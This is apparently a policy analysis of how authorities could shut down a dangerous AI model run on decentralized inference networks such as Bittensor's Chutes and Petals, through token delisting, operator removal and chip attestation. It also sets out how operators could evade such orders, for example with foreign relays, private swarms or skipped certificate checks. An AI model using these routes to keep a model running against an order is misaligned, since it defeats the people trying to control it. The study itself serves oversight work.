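The closest precedent is Monero, whose network kept running after exchanges dropped the token. Its design hides who pays whom, which makes it hard for exchanges to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. Binance, then one of its busiest markets, announced on 6 February 2024 that it would delist Monero two weeks later. The price fell by roughly a third within about a day. Later that year, Kraken stopped offering Monero to customers in the European Economic Area.

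By the summer of 2024 Monero was back near its price before the announcement, and in 2025 it traded well above that level. Bitcoin had gained more than a third over the same period to summer 2024, so Monero still lagged the wider market. People kept using it, with tens of thousands of transactions on an ordinary day, although a flood of spam in March makes that spring's counts hard to interpret. Traders moved to the exchanges that still listed it and to services that swap one cryptocurrency for another.

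Like Bittensor's miners, Monero's can be anonymous, need no permission to join, and get most of their income from newly created tokens. Monero creates 432 new coins a day, worth roughly $71,000 before the announcement and $48,000 after the price fell. The network kept producing blocks throughout.

TAO might do worse than Monero after a delisting. Many people want Monero for private payments, which it still allows after a delisting. People who use Chutes can pay by card and never own TAO, so the token's price depends mostly on investors who expect to resell it, and they would have less reason to keep holding it. Exchanges also dropped Monero one at a time, whereas an emergency order could require every exchange in one or more countries to drop TAO on the same day.

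### Selling without an exchange company

If Coinbase and Kraken delisted TAO, miners could try decentralized exchanges, which work much like Uniswap. *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today* (Bevah, 2026) attributes TAO's rise to $264.83 on 7 September partly to its arrival on Raydium, a decentralized exchange on Solana. Such exchanges have no listing department that could be ordered to remove the token.

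TAO has to cross a bridge to get there, and somebody has to operate that bridge or write the programs that run it. In October, CoinGape reported another bridge, to Robinhood Chain. An authority could pressure the operators of either bridge, and the 2024 theft showed that a bridge can close within minutes.

Large sales also push the price down sharply in a small pool. Bittensor's own pools keep the product of their two token amounts constant, as Maymin describes, and many decentralized exchanges use the same rule. In a pool that follows this rule and holds $1 million of TAO and $1 million of stablecoins, Targon's miners would receive about $40,300 for selling one day's pay of $42,000, and the price of TAO would fall by 8%. If every Bittensor miner sold a day's pay, $360,000 in total, they would receive about $265,000 and the price would fall by 46%. Other traders would normally buy the cheap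 TAO and resell it on an exchange such as Coinbase. After a delisting they could not resell it there, so the price would recover more slowly.

Liquidity is also limited one step earlier, in Bittensor's own pools. According to Gaspar, only four subnets' pools could take a trade of $1 million or more without moving the price by over 2%. Chutes has one of the deepest, at about $53 million in total.

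A miner who ends up with stablecoins can use them to rent GPUs from some owners, but paying an electricity company usually requires a bank account. To move the money into one, the miner needs a licensed exchange that still accepts stablecoins or a private buyer. The issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze tokens in particular wallets. Miners could keep earning after a delisting, but at a worse price and with more work.

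Card payments further weaken the effect of delisting. In the quarter that Chutes presented, customers paid $819,696 of the $1,355,176, or about 60%, in ordinary money, which doesn't depend on TAO being listed. But card companies are regulated too, and an authority could tell them to drop Chutes. In the worked example, customers' payments would then fall from 67 to about 26, unless some customers switched to cryptocurrency. If the token were also worthless, Chutes would cover about a quarter of its costs, probably too little to keep most of its miners.

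### How quickly and how far traffic would fall

Delisting a token is too slow for an authority that wants a dangerous model off the network immediately. Exchanges can stop trading a token within hours of an order, although Binance gave Monero's holders two weeks. The price would start to fall as soon as the news came out, as TAO's did when Covenant left, but operators would take longer to act. Those with spare GPUs and another customer waiting could leave the same day, while those with long leases or faith in TAO might stay for months.

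If the token's price fell as much as Monero's did, and GPU operators responded as the coal plant did in the short run, Chutes's traffic would fall by about a quarter. At 50 billion text tokens a day, that would prevent at most 375 billion over 30 days, while closing the gateway would prevent 1,500 billion. In the longer run, the reduction in traffic would shrink to between 12% and 15%. At the short-run response, the token would have to lose about 90% of its value to cut traffic by 80%, though nobody has measured how GPU operators behave after a fall that large.

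A delisting, like a halt of the chain, would hurt people the order was not aimed at. An authority that objected to only one model could instead ask exchanges to freeze the accounts of the miners who served it. Bittensor's ledger is public, so investigators can follow a miner's alpha into the pool and the resulting TAO to an exchange, which has its customers' names on record. This works only while miners use licensed exchanges. A delisting would drive them elsewhere, and investigators would lose one of their best ways of identifying anonymous operators.

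How long the effect lasted would depend mostly on whether other exchanges also delisted TAO. If only American companies did, trading would continue in Korea and elsewhere, and the price could recover within months, as Monero's did. If most large markets joined the ban, buyers would be scarce for as long as it lasted. Miners who had left could return when the pay improved, if the subnet still had places and their hardware passed attestation. Until then, Chutes would have to keep its gateway open and retain its customers with fewer machines to serve them.

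## Petals: a volunteer network with no token

Petals doesn't pay its node operators, so exchanges and validators can't cut their income as they can a Bittensor miner's. It also has no blockchain and needs no company gateway. An authority should therefore have fewer places to act. But Petals works only while its volunteers together host every part of a model, and few people have a reason to volunteer for long.

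### How a prompt crosses volunteers' machines

A language model consists of layers that run in order, each taking the previous layer's output. Petals splits the layers among volunteers, so someone whose graphics card is too small for a whole model can hold several consecutive layers. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, which would fill the cards of 44 volunteers with 8 gigabytes each. Compressing it to one byte per parameter halves the number of volunteers to 22.

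The user's program keeps only the part of the model that turns text into numbers and back, which is less than 3% of BLOOM. It finds the rest through a distributed hash table, a directory that the participating machines store jointly. Each volunteer's machine announces in the directory which layers it holds and how fast it can run them. The user's program measures the delay to the machines, picks the fastest chain that covers every layer, and sends the prompt through it. The chain produces one token of text, then runs again for the next.

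Volunteers can switch off their computers in the middle of an answer, so the user's program keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine. If one disappears, the program sends that copy to another machine holding the same layers, and the answer continues. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this on a smaller version of BLOOM, with transfers made to fail at random. When one transfer in a thousand failed, a standard method that starts again after each failure slowed from 15.5 text tokens per second to 0.48 on long texts, while Petals's method slowed from 10.7 to 7.76.

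### Speeds measured in 2022 and 2023

The two papers measured how fast one user would receive text. The last two rows give the project's own figures for the "public swarm", Petals' name for the network that anyone can join.

| Model | Machines | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3 machines with one Nvidia T4 each, fast network | 2.29 |
| Same | Same, with a slower connection and a 100-millisecond delay | 1.57 |
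| BLOOM, 176 billion | 10 machines with one RTX 3090 each, fast network | 1.65 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 personal and university machines in Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Public swarm | Up to 6 |
| Falcon, 180 billion | Public swarm | Up to 4 |

The transatlantic test is the most realistic of the controlled measurements. Its speed of 0.83 text tokens per second is about 37 words a minute. Someone with a single graphics card could instead load the model from ordinary memory a few layers at a time, but Borzunov and colleagues calculated that this could never exceed 0.18 tokens per second for BLOOM. The figures for the public swarm come from the Petals package page and are best cases. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces release notes that give about 2 tokens per second for Falcon in the project's chatbot.

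The system also worked for an outsider. In *Petals*, a short blog post from January 2023, Willison reported that BLOOM ran as advertised after he downloaded 8 gigabytes of it.

These speeds were better suited to a patient user than to a business. At 6 text tokens per second, one conversation running nonstop would produce about 520,000 tokens a day. Matching the working figure of 50 billion a day for Chutes would take about 96,000 such conversations at once.

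### Eighty layers and one missing block

Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers. Suppose each volunteer holds a block of ten consecutive layers, which takes about 4.4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Eight volunteers can then run the model if each holds a different block, but the model stops if any of them leaves. Suppose instead that there are 40 volunteers and each block has five holders.

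| Machines lost | Holders left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5, from five different blocks | 4 or 5 for every block | The model runs at 80% of its former capacity |
| 32, four from every block | 1 for every block | The model runs at 20% of its former capacity |
| 5, all from the same block | None for that block, 5 for the others | The model stops |

The machines that hold the least-covered block limit the whole network, because every text token has to pass through that block. A model with only 70 of its 80 layers online can't answer at all. *Public Petals Swarm*, a guide by the outside company Kalavai for people joining the network, says they must wait for more machines if no machine holds some part of a model.

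As a defence, each Petals machine periodically checks whether moving to other layers would speed up the network by at least 20%, and moves if so. In the third case, some of the 35 remaining machines would download the missing block and switch to it. Its ten layers come to 17.5 gigabytes at the original two bytes per parameter. Downloading them would take about 23 minutes at 100 megabits per second, the minimum connection that the 2022 paper requires of volunteers. The model would then run at about 80% of its former capacity.

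Borzunov and colleagues tested the balancing method in a simulation with 206 virtual machines, each holding one to ten of a model's 70 layers. The number of machines online followed a daily cycle, from more than 100 at the peak to between 15 and 25 at the low. An average machine held five or six layers, so covering the model took at least 13 average machines. With full balancing, the network kept every layer covered throughout and mostly stayed within 10% to 15% of the best possible speed. When machines chose layers at random and never moved, the network produced nothing most of the time.

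The simulation is good evidence that Petals can survive the ordinary joining and leaving of machines. It is weaker evidence that the network could survive a shutdown order, because it did not test deliberately removing, all at once, every machine that held a particular block. Petals' design should let it recover from that too, as long as enough machines remain and can still download the missing layers.

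An authority would therefore gain little by removing the five volunteers one at a time, because the software would refill the block as it emptied. Removing all five in the same hour would stop the model for about half an hour. Removing 33 of the 40 would stop it until someone joined, since seven machines of this size can't hold eight blocks.

Bigger models are more fragile because they are split into more blocks, and each block needs a holder. If each of the 40 machines had an even chance of going offline, and the rest kept the same blocks, the chance that all eight blocks still had a holder would be (1 − 0.5⁵)⁸, or 78%. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 63 volunteers with 8-gigabyte cards to hold one full copy. With five holders for each of 63 blocks, the chance would fall to 14%. Balancing would often fill the gaps, but there would be more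 of them, and more volunteers would have to stay.

### What an order could still reach

Petals has no sudo key or payments to stop, but an authority could still find someone to write to.

| Target | Effect on the public swarm | Does a private swarm need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default first-contact servers | New users and volunteers can't find the network until they get another address | No, it uses its own |
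| Status page and chat site | Web visitors lose access; software on users' own computers keeps working | No |
| Hugging Face, which hosts the model files | Machines can't download layers they don't already have | Only until its members have copies |
| Maintainers | No repairs and no support for new kinds of model | It can keep using the software it has |
| Volunteers | The model slows, or stops if a block has no holder | Yes |

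The first-contact servers matter because a new machine has to reach at least one participant before it can read the shared directory. Yandex Research's *Petals* explains that the software connects to the public network automatically, so ordinary users never see this step. If the servers closed, machines already in the network would probably continue, because they know one another's addresses. Someone could post a new address in a chat group within hours. Petals' published status-page code lets the organiser of a private swarm replace the default addresses.

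The chat site is a small gateway that passes visitors' messages to the swarm through a web server, which other people's applications can also use. An order could close it as easily as it could close Chutes's gateway, but would affect only the people and applications that depend on it.

Hugging Face, a company that stores open-weight models for download, may be the most useful target. Petals's machines fetch their layers directly from it, and Llama's users have to request access and log in first. Removing a model there would not affect layers that volunteers had already loaded, but it would hamper the balancing, because machines could no longer download a missing block. Removing the files and then taking all five holders of a block offline could keep the model down until somebody supplied those layers from a private copy. Many such copies of a popular open-weight model exist, so the delay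 might last days at most.

Volunteers on the public swarm are easier to find than miners on Chutes. Users' programs need to find the machines that hold each layer, so the directory is open to anyone who connects, and an investigator could trace many of the machines through their internet addresses. Some volunteers are behind firewalls and connect through relays, as four of the 14 machines in the transatlantic test did, which would make them harder to trace. Others want to be known, and the status page offers to show the name of anyone who holds ten or more layers.

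An authority could also join the network, since anyone can, and use its machines to read users' prompts or corrupt the answers. Nobody checks volunteers' work on Petals, and Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that a volunteer could deliberately return wrong results or reconstruct prompts from the numbers that reach the model's first layers. Users could send each prompt through two separate chains and compare the results, though this would halve the network's capacity. Since version 2.1, users have also been able to block particular machines, but a blocked machine's owner could probably return under a new identity.

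The developers' proposed remedy would have made Petals more like Bittensor. In the 2023 paper, validator machines would test the others with disguised requests, ban those that cheated and award the rest points that volunteers could spend on faster service. An early description of Petals promised such rewards, called "bloom points". If the project had built this system, the people running the validators could have excluded a volunteer on a government's orders.

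A private swarm avoids most of these problems because its members choose one another, but it needs enough of them to keep the model running. Eight members with ten layers each could run Llama 2, but the model would stop whenever one of them went offline. Having two members hold each block would take 16 people. A group that size could still keep a banned model running without appearing in any public directory. Because it would serve only its own members, it would matter little to an authority worried about total volume, but it would still concern one worried about a few dangerous users.

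### The public swarm today

Work on Petals stopped about two years ago. The developers last changed the code on 7 September 2024 and last published a numbered release about three years ago, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a late October 2026 listing. Two accounts, Borzunov's and one called justheuristic, made 427 of the project's 513 recorded changes, so the software depended on very few people.

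The Python package index recorded 292 downloads of Petals in the latest month, compared with 501 in an earlier monthly count on Ecosyste.ms. Neither number measures users well, because automated systems also download packages, and volunteers who follow Petals's instructions install the software from GitHub, which the counts leave out.

These records don't show how many machines remain online or whether they still cover a whole model. The README lists the models the software can run, including Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and Mixtral, both from 2024, but a listed model may have no volunteers. The status page shows the machines online at any moment, so it could answer both questions for a given day.

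Petals seems to have declined without being ordered to shut down. Its release notes and code records contain no sign of an order, although they might not mention a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Ordinary causes are enough to explain the decline. The 2022 paper had already warned that people could use the network without contributing to it, since sharing a machine was not required. Hosted services also began selling access to open-weight models cheaply, at speeds that a chain of home computers could not match.

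An order against a dangerous new model would currently have little to stop on Petals. The software runs models built like BLOOM, Llama, Falcon or Mixtral, and a model with a different internal design would need new code. The licence allows anyone to write that code, and GitHub users have made more than 600 copies of the software.

### Newer networks of home computers

Other developers have taken up the idea in SwarmLLM, a free program in early development that joins people's computers into a peer-to-peer network that can run models of 70 billion parameters or more. Its developers were still adding features in September 2026, including a way to split a model between a computer's graphics card and its main processor. The software keeps a credit balance for each machine, according to SwarmLLM's *Prometheus Metrics*. If users come to need credits to get answers, whoever controls the accounting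 could become a target. The program reports how long requests take on each operator's machine, but comparing its speed with that of Petals would require testing the same model on similar hardware.

Some newer software changes Petals' weak points. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each text token. Developers can give every machine the shared part of such a model, copy the most important experts everywhere and spread the others around. Each machine can then answer a prompt by itself, so losing one doesn't break a chain. Groups of machines can also advertise themselves through Nostr, a messaging system with many independent relay servers, so there is no single set of first-contact addresses to close.

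*OpenTela* (2026) describes a larger unpaid service, apparently running on institutions' machines instead of home computers. Over more than 22 months, the service provided 15 billion text tokens to over 1,000 researchers. At the working figure, Chutes would serve that many in about seven hours. All OpenTela users go through one web address, which handles their accounts and directs their requests, so the operators could switch the service off in minutes.

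### Volunteers have no pay to lose

Delisting a token, freezing a ledger or scoring a miner zero would not affect Petals volunteers, who earn no tokens and already pay for their own electricity. A 300-watt graphics card running all day uses 7.2 kilowatt-hours, which costs about a dollar at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A volunteer also has little reason to resist. Someone who spends a dollar a day on a hobby is unlikely to hire a lawyer after receiving an official letter, and may quit after reading that someone else got one. The most committed volunteers would stay, but the model would run only if there were enough of them to cover every layer. Pay lets Chutes keep hundreds of server clusters running for strangers, and Petals never found a substitute for pay.

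An emergency order might revive a volunteer network. If hosted services withdrew a popular open-weight model, people who wanted it would have more reason to share machines than when they could buy the same answers cheaply. Whether they could replace the lost service would depend on the model's size. Forty people with gaming computers could run a 70-billion-parameter model with several copies of each layer, but running a 500-billion-parameter model with five copies of each layer would take at least 315 people.

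## Removing node operators faster than new ones join

Machines join and leave these networks every week, so removing an operator reduces inference capacity only until a replacement joins. Permissionless entry does little to protect a gateway or a ledger, but it makes removing operators less effective. The outcome depends on whether an authority can find and remove machines faster than other people are able and willing to add new ones.

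### How removals and arrivals set a network's size

Let N be the number of machines on a network, r the share that leave each week for any reason, and e the number that join each week.

- Machines next week = N × (1 − r) + e
- The number settles where departures equal arrivals, at e ÷ r

Suppose a network has 10,000 machines, and each week 10% of its current machines leave and 300 join. In the first week it loses 1,000 and gains 300. The losses get smaller as the network shrinks, and at 3,000 machines the 300 that leave balance the 300 that join. The gap between the network's size and 3,000 halves about every seven weeks.

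| Weeks after removals begin | Machines left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 7,600 |
| 7 | 6,350 |
| 13 | 4,800 |
| 26 | 3,450 |
| 52 | 3,030 |

Some of these departures are voluntary. If the network had held steady at 10,000 machines while 300 joined each week, 3% were already leaving each week, and the authority would have to remove another 7%, or 700 machines in the first week. Once the network had shrunk to 3,000, the authority would still have to remove 210 a week to stop it from growing again.

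The network's size is sensitive to both rates. With 600 machines joining each week, it would settle at 6,000. With 300 joining, the authority would have to raise departures to 30% a week to shrink it to 1,000.

If traffic fell in proportion to the number of machines, a network that normally serves 50 billion text tokens a day would serve about 200 billion fewer over the first 30 days of removals. Closing the gateway would cut 1,500 billion over the same period. After a year of removals, the network would still serve about 15 billion tokens a day.

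The formula counts everyone who joins, including operators who were just removed. They may return with a new wallet, hosting company or country, so the authority has to consider how hard it has made coming back.

### Finding the people behind the machines

Most Bittensor miners publish their internet addresses on the chain, because validators have to reach a miner to test it, according to Bittensor's *Mining*. Anybody can read these addresses, and Taostats' *Distribution Data* groups a subnet's miners by address and by the key that owns them. An investigator can usually trace an address to a hosting company or internet provider, which knows who pays the bill. A careful miner could publish a relay's address instead, and the investigator would then have to ask the relay's operator.

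Chutes is an exception, because it tells its miners not to publish an address, since their machines open the connection to the company's servers themselves. Miners instead register every server with the company, giving its address and GPU details, according to Chutes' *Servers API Reference*. An authority with Chutes' cooperation could therefore get a list of machines, but it would hardly need one, because the company could close the gateway.

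If Chutes refused, hosting companies could help remove its miners. Chutes requires each machine to have its own fixed address and does not accept the cheap shared machines from marketplaces such as Runpod and Vast. Its miners therefore tend to rent whole servers from firms that have contracts and payment records. Those firms can't read the encrypted traffic, but they can see which customers' machines stay connected to Chutes's servers. A miner may use several hosting companies, so losing one contract might take only part of its fleet offline.

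Akash's providers are the easiest to find. When a provider registers, it records on the blockchain the web address where tenants send their software. It also lists attributes such as its region and hardware. io.net's suppliers have accounts with the company. Exchanges can supply the names of operators who sell tokens through them.

Knowing an operator's name is useful only if some authority has power over that operator. The closest evidence on operators' locations comes from the computers that run blockchains. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) mapped the internet addresses of these computers across many cryptocurrencies and found more than half of them in the United States and Germany, and over 80% in nine countries. Some networks, including Solana, also relied heavily on a few hosting companies, while Bitcoin and Polkadot did so much less.

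GPU servers could be distributed differently from blockchain computers. They need more electricity and cooling, which could concentrate them further, but cheap power might also draw them to countries with few blockchain computers. If GPU servers did follow the same pattern, two governments acting in the same week could remove half of the 10,000 machines in the example. With 300 machines joining each week and 3% leaving as usual, the network would need about 23 weeks to regain half of its loss. The removal would prevent the network from generating about 700 billion text tokens in the first 30 days, more than three times as many as removing 10% of machines every week would.

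Ownership is less concentrated among miners than among validators. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (one wallet earns everything), Lui and Sun measured pay inequality in the median subnet at 0.50 for miners and 0.98 for validators. An authority could not stop most of a subnet's mining by writing to the owners of three or four wallets, as it might with the validators. These figures predate subnet tokens, though.

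### What a newcomer has to do

To mine on Bittensor, a newcomer pays a fee in TAO and receives one of a subnet's places, with no application or waiting list. The fee halves every 360 blocks, about 72 minutes, and rises by 26% with each registration. Three registrations in 72 minutes therefore leave the fee almost unchanged, since 1.26³ is about 2. At that pace a subnet can admit 60 newcomers a day.

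A typical subnet reserves at most 64 of its 256 places for validators, according to Bittensor, which leaves 192 for miners. If an authority removed all 192 miners, newcomers could take their places in just over three days without driving up the registration fee.

Joining during a sudden rush would cost more. By default, the fee can't fall below 0.0005 TAO or rise above 100 TAO. Starting from the minimum, the 31st person to register in quick succession would pay about 0.5 TAO, the 41st about 5 TAO, and the 54th the maximum, about $25,000 at late October's price. The fee slows registration during a rush but hardly affects someone willing to wait until the next day.

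When all 256 places on a subnet are taken, each new registration evicts the participant who earns least. Newcomers are protected from eviction for 4,096 blocks (about 13.7 hours) by default, and many subnets protect them for longer. Operators who lose their machines in a shutdown earn nothing, so they are soon among the first evicted.

Because anyone can join a subnet, an authority could also register idle machines to push out working ones. It would have to keep paying to register them, because they would earn the least and be removed once their protection ended. The smallest miners would be pushed out first and the largest, who supply most of the computing, last.

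Places matter less on Chutes, because the company advises miners to hold only one each and add all their servers to it. Ten miners could bring a thousand machines. The larger obstacle to replacing miners is that Chutes bases pay on total computing time over the past seven days. A new miner with the same machines as an established rival has only a seventh of the rival's total after one day, and catches up after a week. The TAO Daily reported in the spring that Chutes was developing a pool for miners' capacity. This could make joining easier for people with few machines.

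Lui and Sun counted 106,839 miner wallets on Bittensor over 99 weeks, an average of about 1,080 new ones a week. The 64 subnets had room for between 12,000 and 16,000 miners, so new wallets took 7% to 9% of the places each week. The share must have been higher in the early months, when there were fewer subnets. These figures overstate how quickly new operators and machines joined, because evicted miners often try again with a new wallet, and a new wallet does not have to bring a new machine.

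Anyone can register as a provider on Akash. An auditor, usually Overclock Labs, may then sign the provider's attributes to confirm them, and tenants can choose to accept bids only from audited providers. If an order forced Overclock Labs to stop signing for new providers, tenants who require its signature would have no new providers to rent from. Other tenants could accept unaudited providers or trust a different auditor.

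io.net learned in April 2024 that registrations can be almost meaningless. The company was preparing to launch its token and had promised rewards to suppliers, and people tried to register about 1.8 million fake processors, according to Ahmad Shadid, its chief executive at the time. They used altered software to claim hardware they did not have. io.net responded by making each processor solve a test problem, and by its own account the number of connected processors fell from around 600,000 to around 10,000.

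A government relying on the earlier count would have thought it needed to remove sixty times as many machines as existed. The company could also use its test to block new operators, since io.net runs the test and can fail a newcomer for any reason, including an order to admit nobody from a particular country.

### Chips that can be refused

Chutes relies on chip makers to tell real machines from fake ones. Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* (2025) described attested machines as an addition to the ordinary checks on all miners. By June 2026, attested machines had become compulsory.

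Chutes describes the check in its security documentation. The company's servers send the machine a random number so that it can't reuse an old answer. The machine's Intel processor signs the number together with a record of the software loaded at startup, and the GPUs provide their own report. Chutes checks that genuine Intel and NVIDIA chips produced the evidence and compares the software record with its approved version. According to Agar, Chutes runs the check when the machine starts, when the miner adds it to the network, and whenever a model is launched.

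This shrinks the pool of possible newcomers, because few people have suitable hardware at home. The company's mining guide still recommends owning a variety of GPUs, including cheap ones such as Nvidia's T4, which can't produce this evidence. Until June the attested network accepted only Nvidia's Hopper generation and the RTX Pro 6000. Agar then announced the first of the newer B200 and B300 machines.

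Hardware attestation also gives two American companies, Intel and NVIDIA, a say in who may join. Intel issues a certificate for each server processor and publishes lists of those it has cancelled. NVIDIA's GPUs have identity certificates too, and NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports their status in real time. If NVIDIA cancels a certificate, the attestation check fails, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the owner to stop using the device and replace it.

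Intel has used this power at least once. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers built a program that produced fake proofs with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its cancellation lists on 9 November, after which the proofs should have failed. It warned that the researchers' sample checker would keep accepting them because it used a stored copy of the old list. Intel says stored lists expire 30 days after download, so a cancellation could take up to a month to reach a company that rarely refreshes its copy.

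Cancelling a GPU's certificate lasts longer than banning a wallet, because a banned miner can create another wallet in a minute and pay the fee, while the GPU stays cancelled whoever registers it. An authority would need to know which chips to cancel. Chutes has the details of its miners' GPUs, and NVIDIA may also have a list. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its online attestation service, the service collects the internet address and unique identity of each GPU it checks, and deletes them when it no longer needs them.

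NVIDIA could also put pressure on Chutes without identifying any miners. It announced that, from August 2025, its attestation services would require an account and a key. According to Intel, even software that checks GPUs locally depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. If the requirement took effect as announced, closing Chutes's account could stop new models from launching. Models already running would probably continue until their machines restarted.

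Chutes could get around this by opening another account, going through an intermediary, or storing the reference values and skipping the check on whether a certificate is still valid. Customers who verify machines themselves might object to skipping that check, since it would also let in chips whose certificates NVIDIA had revoked for good reason.

The chip makers' power is limited, because a GPU with a cancelled certificate can still run a model. Its owner can't prove to Chutes that it is genuine, but could rent it out on Akash, where attestation is optional for providers, according to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute (TEE) Support*. Intel and NVIDIA would also have a commercial reason to resist. Banks and cloud companies buy attestation features on the understanding that a failed check means a security problem, and they might trust the checks less if a failure could also mean that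 a government objected to the owner's customers.

Attestation may become stricter because someone with physical access to a server can extract its signing key and forge proofs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains this weakness and reports that one team of researchers advised networks to stop letting just anyone join as a trusted machine.

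The article favors an Intel scheme in which the hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular server. If Chutes required that signature, hosting companies would decide which machines could join, and an order to those companies could block newcomers as well as remove existing miners. The scheme is optional, and its tools had not been released when the article was written.

| What the authority takes away | Who has to act | What the operator needs to return |
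|---|---|---|
| Place on the subnet | Subnet validators, or Chutes | A new wallet, the fee, and on Chutes a week to rebuild full pay |
| Rented server | Hosting company | A server from another company |
| Hardware | Police or customs | New GPUs |
| Chip's certificate | Intel or NVIDIA | Another chip, or a network that does not check |

### How pay affects the number of newcomers

An authority can also try to reduce e, the number of machines that join. If the token's price falls, joining pays less and fewer people add machines. But each removal leaves fewer machines to share the same emissions, so pay per machine rises and attracts newcomers.

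The table shows the size at which the 10,000-machine network would settle if 10% of its machines left each week, under two assumptions about how many join. In the first, the number of newcomers rises and falls with the token's price alone. In the second, it rises and falls with what one machine earns, which depends on both the price and the number of machines sharing the emissions.

| Token price | Machines left if newcomers follow the price | Machines left if newcomers follow pay per machine |
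|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| Halved | 1,500 | 3,900 |
| Down 90% | 300 | 1,700 |

The last column comes from setting departures equal to arrivals: 0.1 × N = 300 × price ratio × 10,000 ÷ N. If operators behave this way, removing them from a network with healthy emissions is much harder than the basic formula suggests. Adding a delisting would help, but much less than the middle column implies.

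Chutes's experience suggests that when a network loses GPUs, pay for the remaining operators can also fall. In March 2026, TAO Daily's *Chutes Emissions Are at a Post-dTAO Low* described a vicious circle in which fewer GPUs made the service less reliable, which led investors to withdraw, which reduced the subnet's emissions. Bittensor has since changed the rule that linked emissions to investment flows, but an unreliable service could still lower the alpha price.

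After December, Chutes lost two-thirds of its machines over 22 weeks, or about 5% a week, though no order caused the loss. Entry was open, but new operators did not replace the lost machines because GPUs were scarce and the people allowed to join had better offers.

The risk of removal also discourages newcomers. If 10% of machines are removed each week, a machine lasts ten weeks on average. A miner who rents can tolerate that, because the slow first week on Chutes costs about half a week's pay, or 5% of what the machine would otherwise earn in its ten weeks.

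An owner whose server might be seized, by contrast, risks losing hardware that costs several hundred thousand dollars new, while renting out its eight GPUs at the spring's high price of $4.95 an hour earns about $66,500 in ten weeks. A few well-publicized seizures might therefore reduce e more than many cancelled rentals would, at least in countries where people expected police raids.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

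China removed more operators from a permissionless network than any other government has. In May 2021 its State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining, and over the following weeks provincial governments shut mines and cut off their electricity. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how decentralized blockchains are, reports that China had hosted as much as 70.9% of Bitcoin's computing power. Within a month, the network's total fell from 197 to 68 exahashes per second. (An exahash is a billion billion attempts at Bitcoin's puzzle.)

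These figures exaggerate the fall somewhat. Bitcoin's computing power is estimated from how quickly blocks appear, and these estimates fluctuate from day to day. Weekly averages show a drop of about half, which fits better with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's estimate that China's share had already fallen to about 46% by April 2021.

By December, about five months after the low, the total was back near its former level. Some of the replacements were the same machines, which their owners had shipped to countries with room and cheap power for them. In 2022 more than a third of mining was in the United States, 18% in Kazakhstan and 11% in Russia, according to *SoK*.

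Mining also continued inside China. The Cambridge centre estimated each country's share from the internet addresses that miners used to connect to mining pools, groups that share their earnings. Its estimate for China fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22% in September. Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The centre thought it more likely that many had kept working behind foreign relays and later stopped bothering to hide. The two months of zeros are therefore unreliable, and visible addresses could also mislead anyone judging the effect of a shutdown of Chutes.

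The recovery gives a rough value for the replacement formula. Bitcoin regained 129 exahashes in about 22 weeks, or nearly 6 a week, which is 3% of the old total. To hold the network at half its former size against that inflow, governments would have had to remove about 6% of the remaining machines every week, wherever they were, but China removed only machines within its borders.

The ban was still effective as an emergency measure. It took weeks to work, but it roughly halved the network and kept it well below its old level for months. That might satisfy a government that needed time to repair a dangerous model, but it would have failed one that wanted the model gone permanently.

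### GPUs compared with mining machines

When China banned Bitcoin mining, miners could export, hide or scrap their machines. The owner of a banned GPU service would probably rent the hardware to a customer with a legal use for it. Obeying would cost most data centres little, so they seem less likely to resume in secret, as some miners did. Shipping the machines abroad would also be harder, since American export controls restrict where the most powerful AI chips may go.

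The flexibility of GPUs also helps newcomers, who can replace a Chutes miner using almost any recent data-centre server that already runs AI models. The stock of these servers is very large and grows every month. By comparison, replacing a Chinese Bitcoin miner meant buying mining machines and finding power for them.

Much of the data-centre hardware belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, cites Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Those companies could keep a forbidden model off their own machines, and their lawyers would probably insist on it. The other half came from many smaller buyers, and a few hundred of their servers would be enough for a subnet the size of Targon.

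Price is now the main obstacle for new operators. Arpu, a business newsletter, reported in the summer of 2026 that Amazon had raised prices by 20% for advance reservations of its most powerful Nvidia machines. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining left many machines idle, which made them cheaper for people elsewhere. A ban on one AI model would not create a similar glut of GPUs while other customers were competing for them.

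A large Bitcoin mine draws tens of megawatts, so Chinese officials could look for unusual electricity use. Targon's emissions would pay for roughly 760 GPUs, which draw about a megawatt in total and may be spread over a dozen data centres full of similar equipment, so an electricity company would not notice them. Investigators would have to rely on records such as sales records, hosting contracts and the logs of attestation services. A relay abroad can hide an attested machine's address, as it hid the Chinese miners', but the GPU must still give its unique identity each time it proves that it is genuine.
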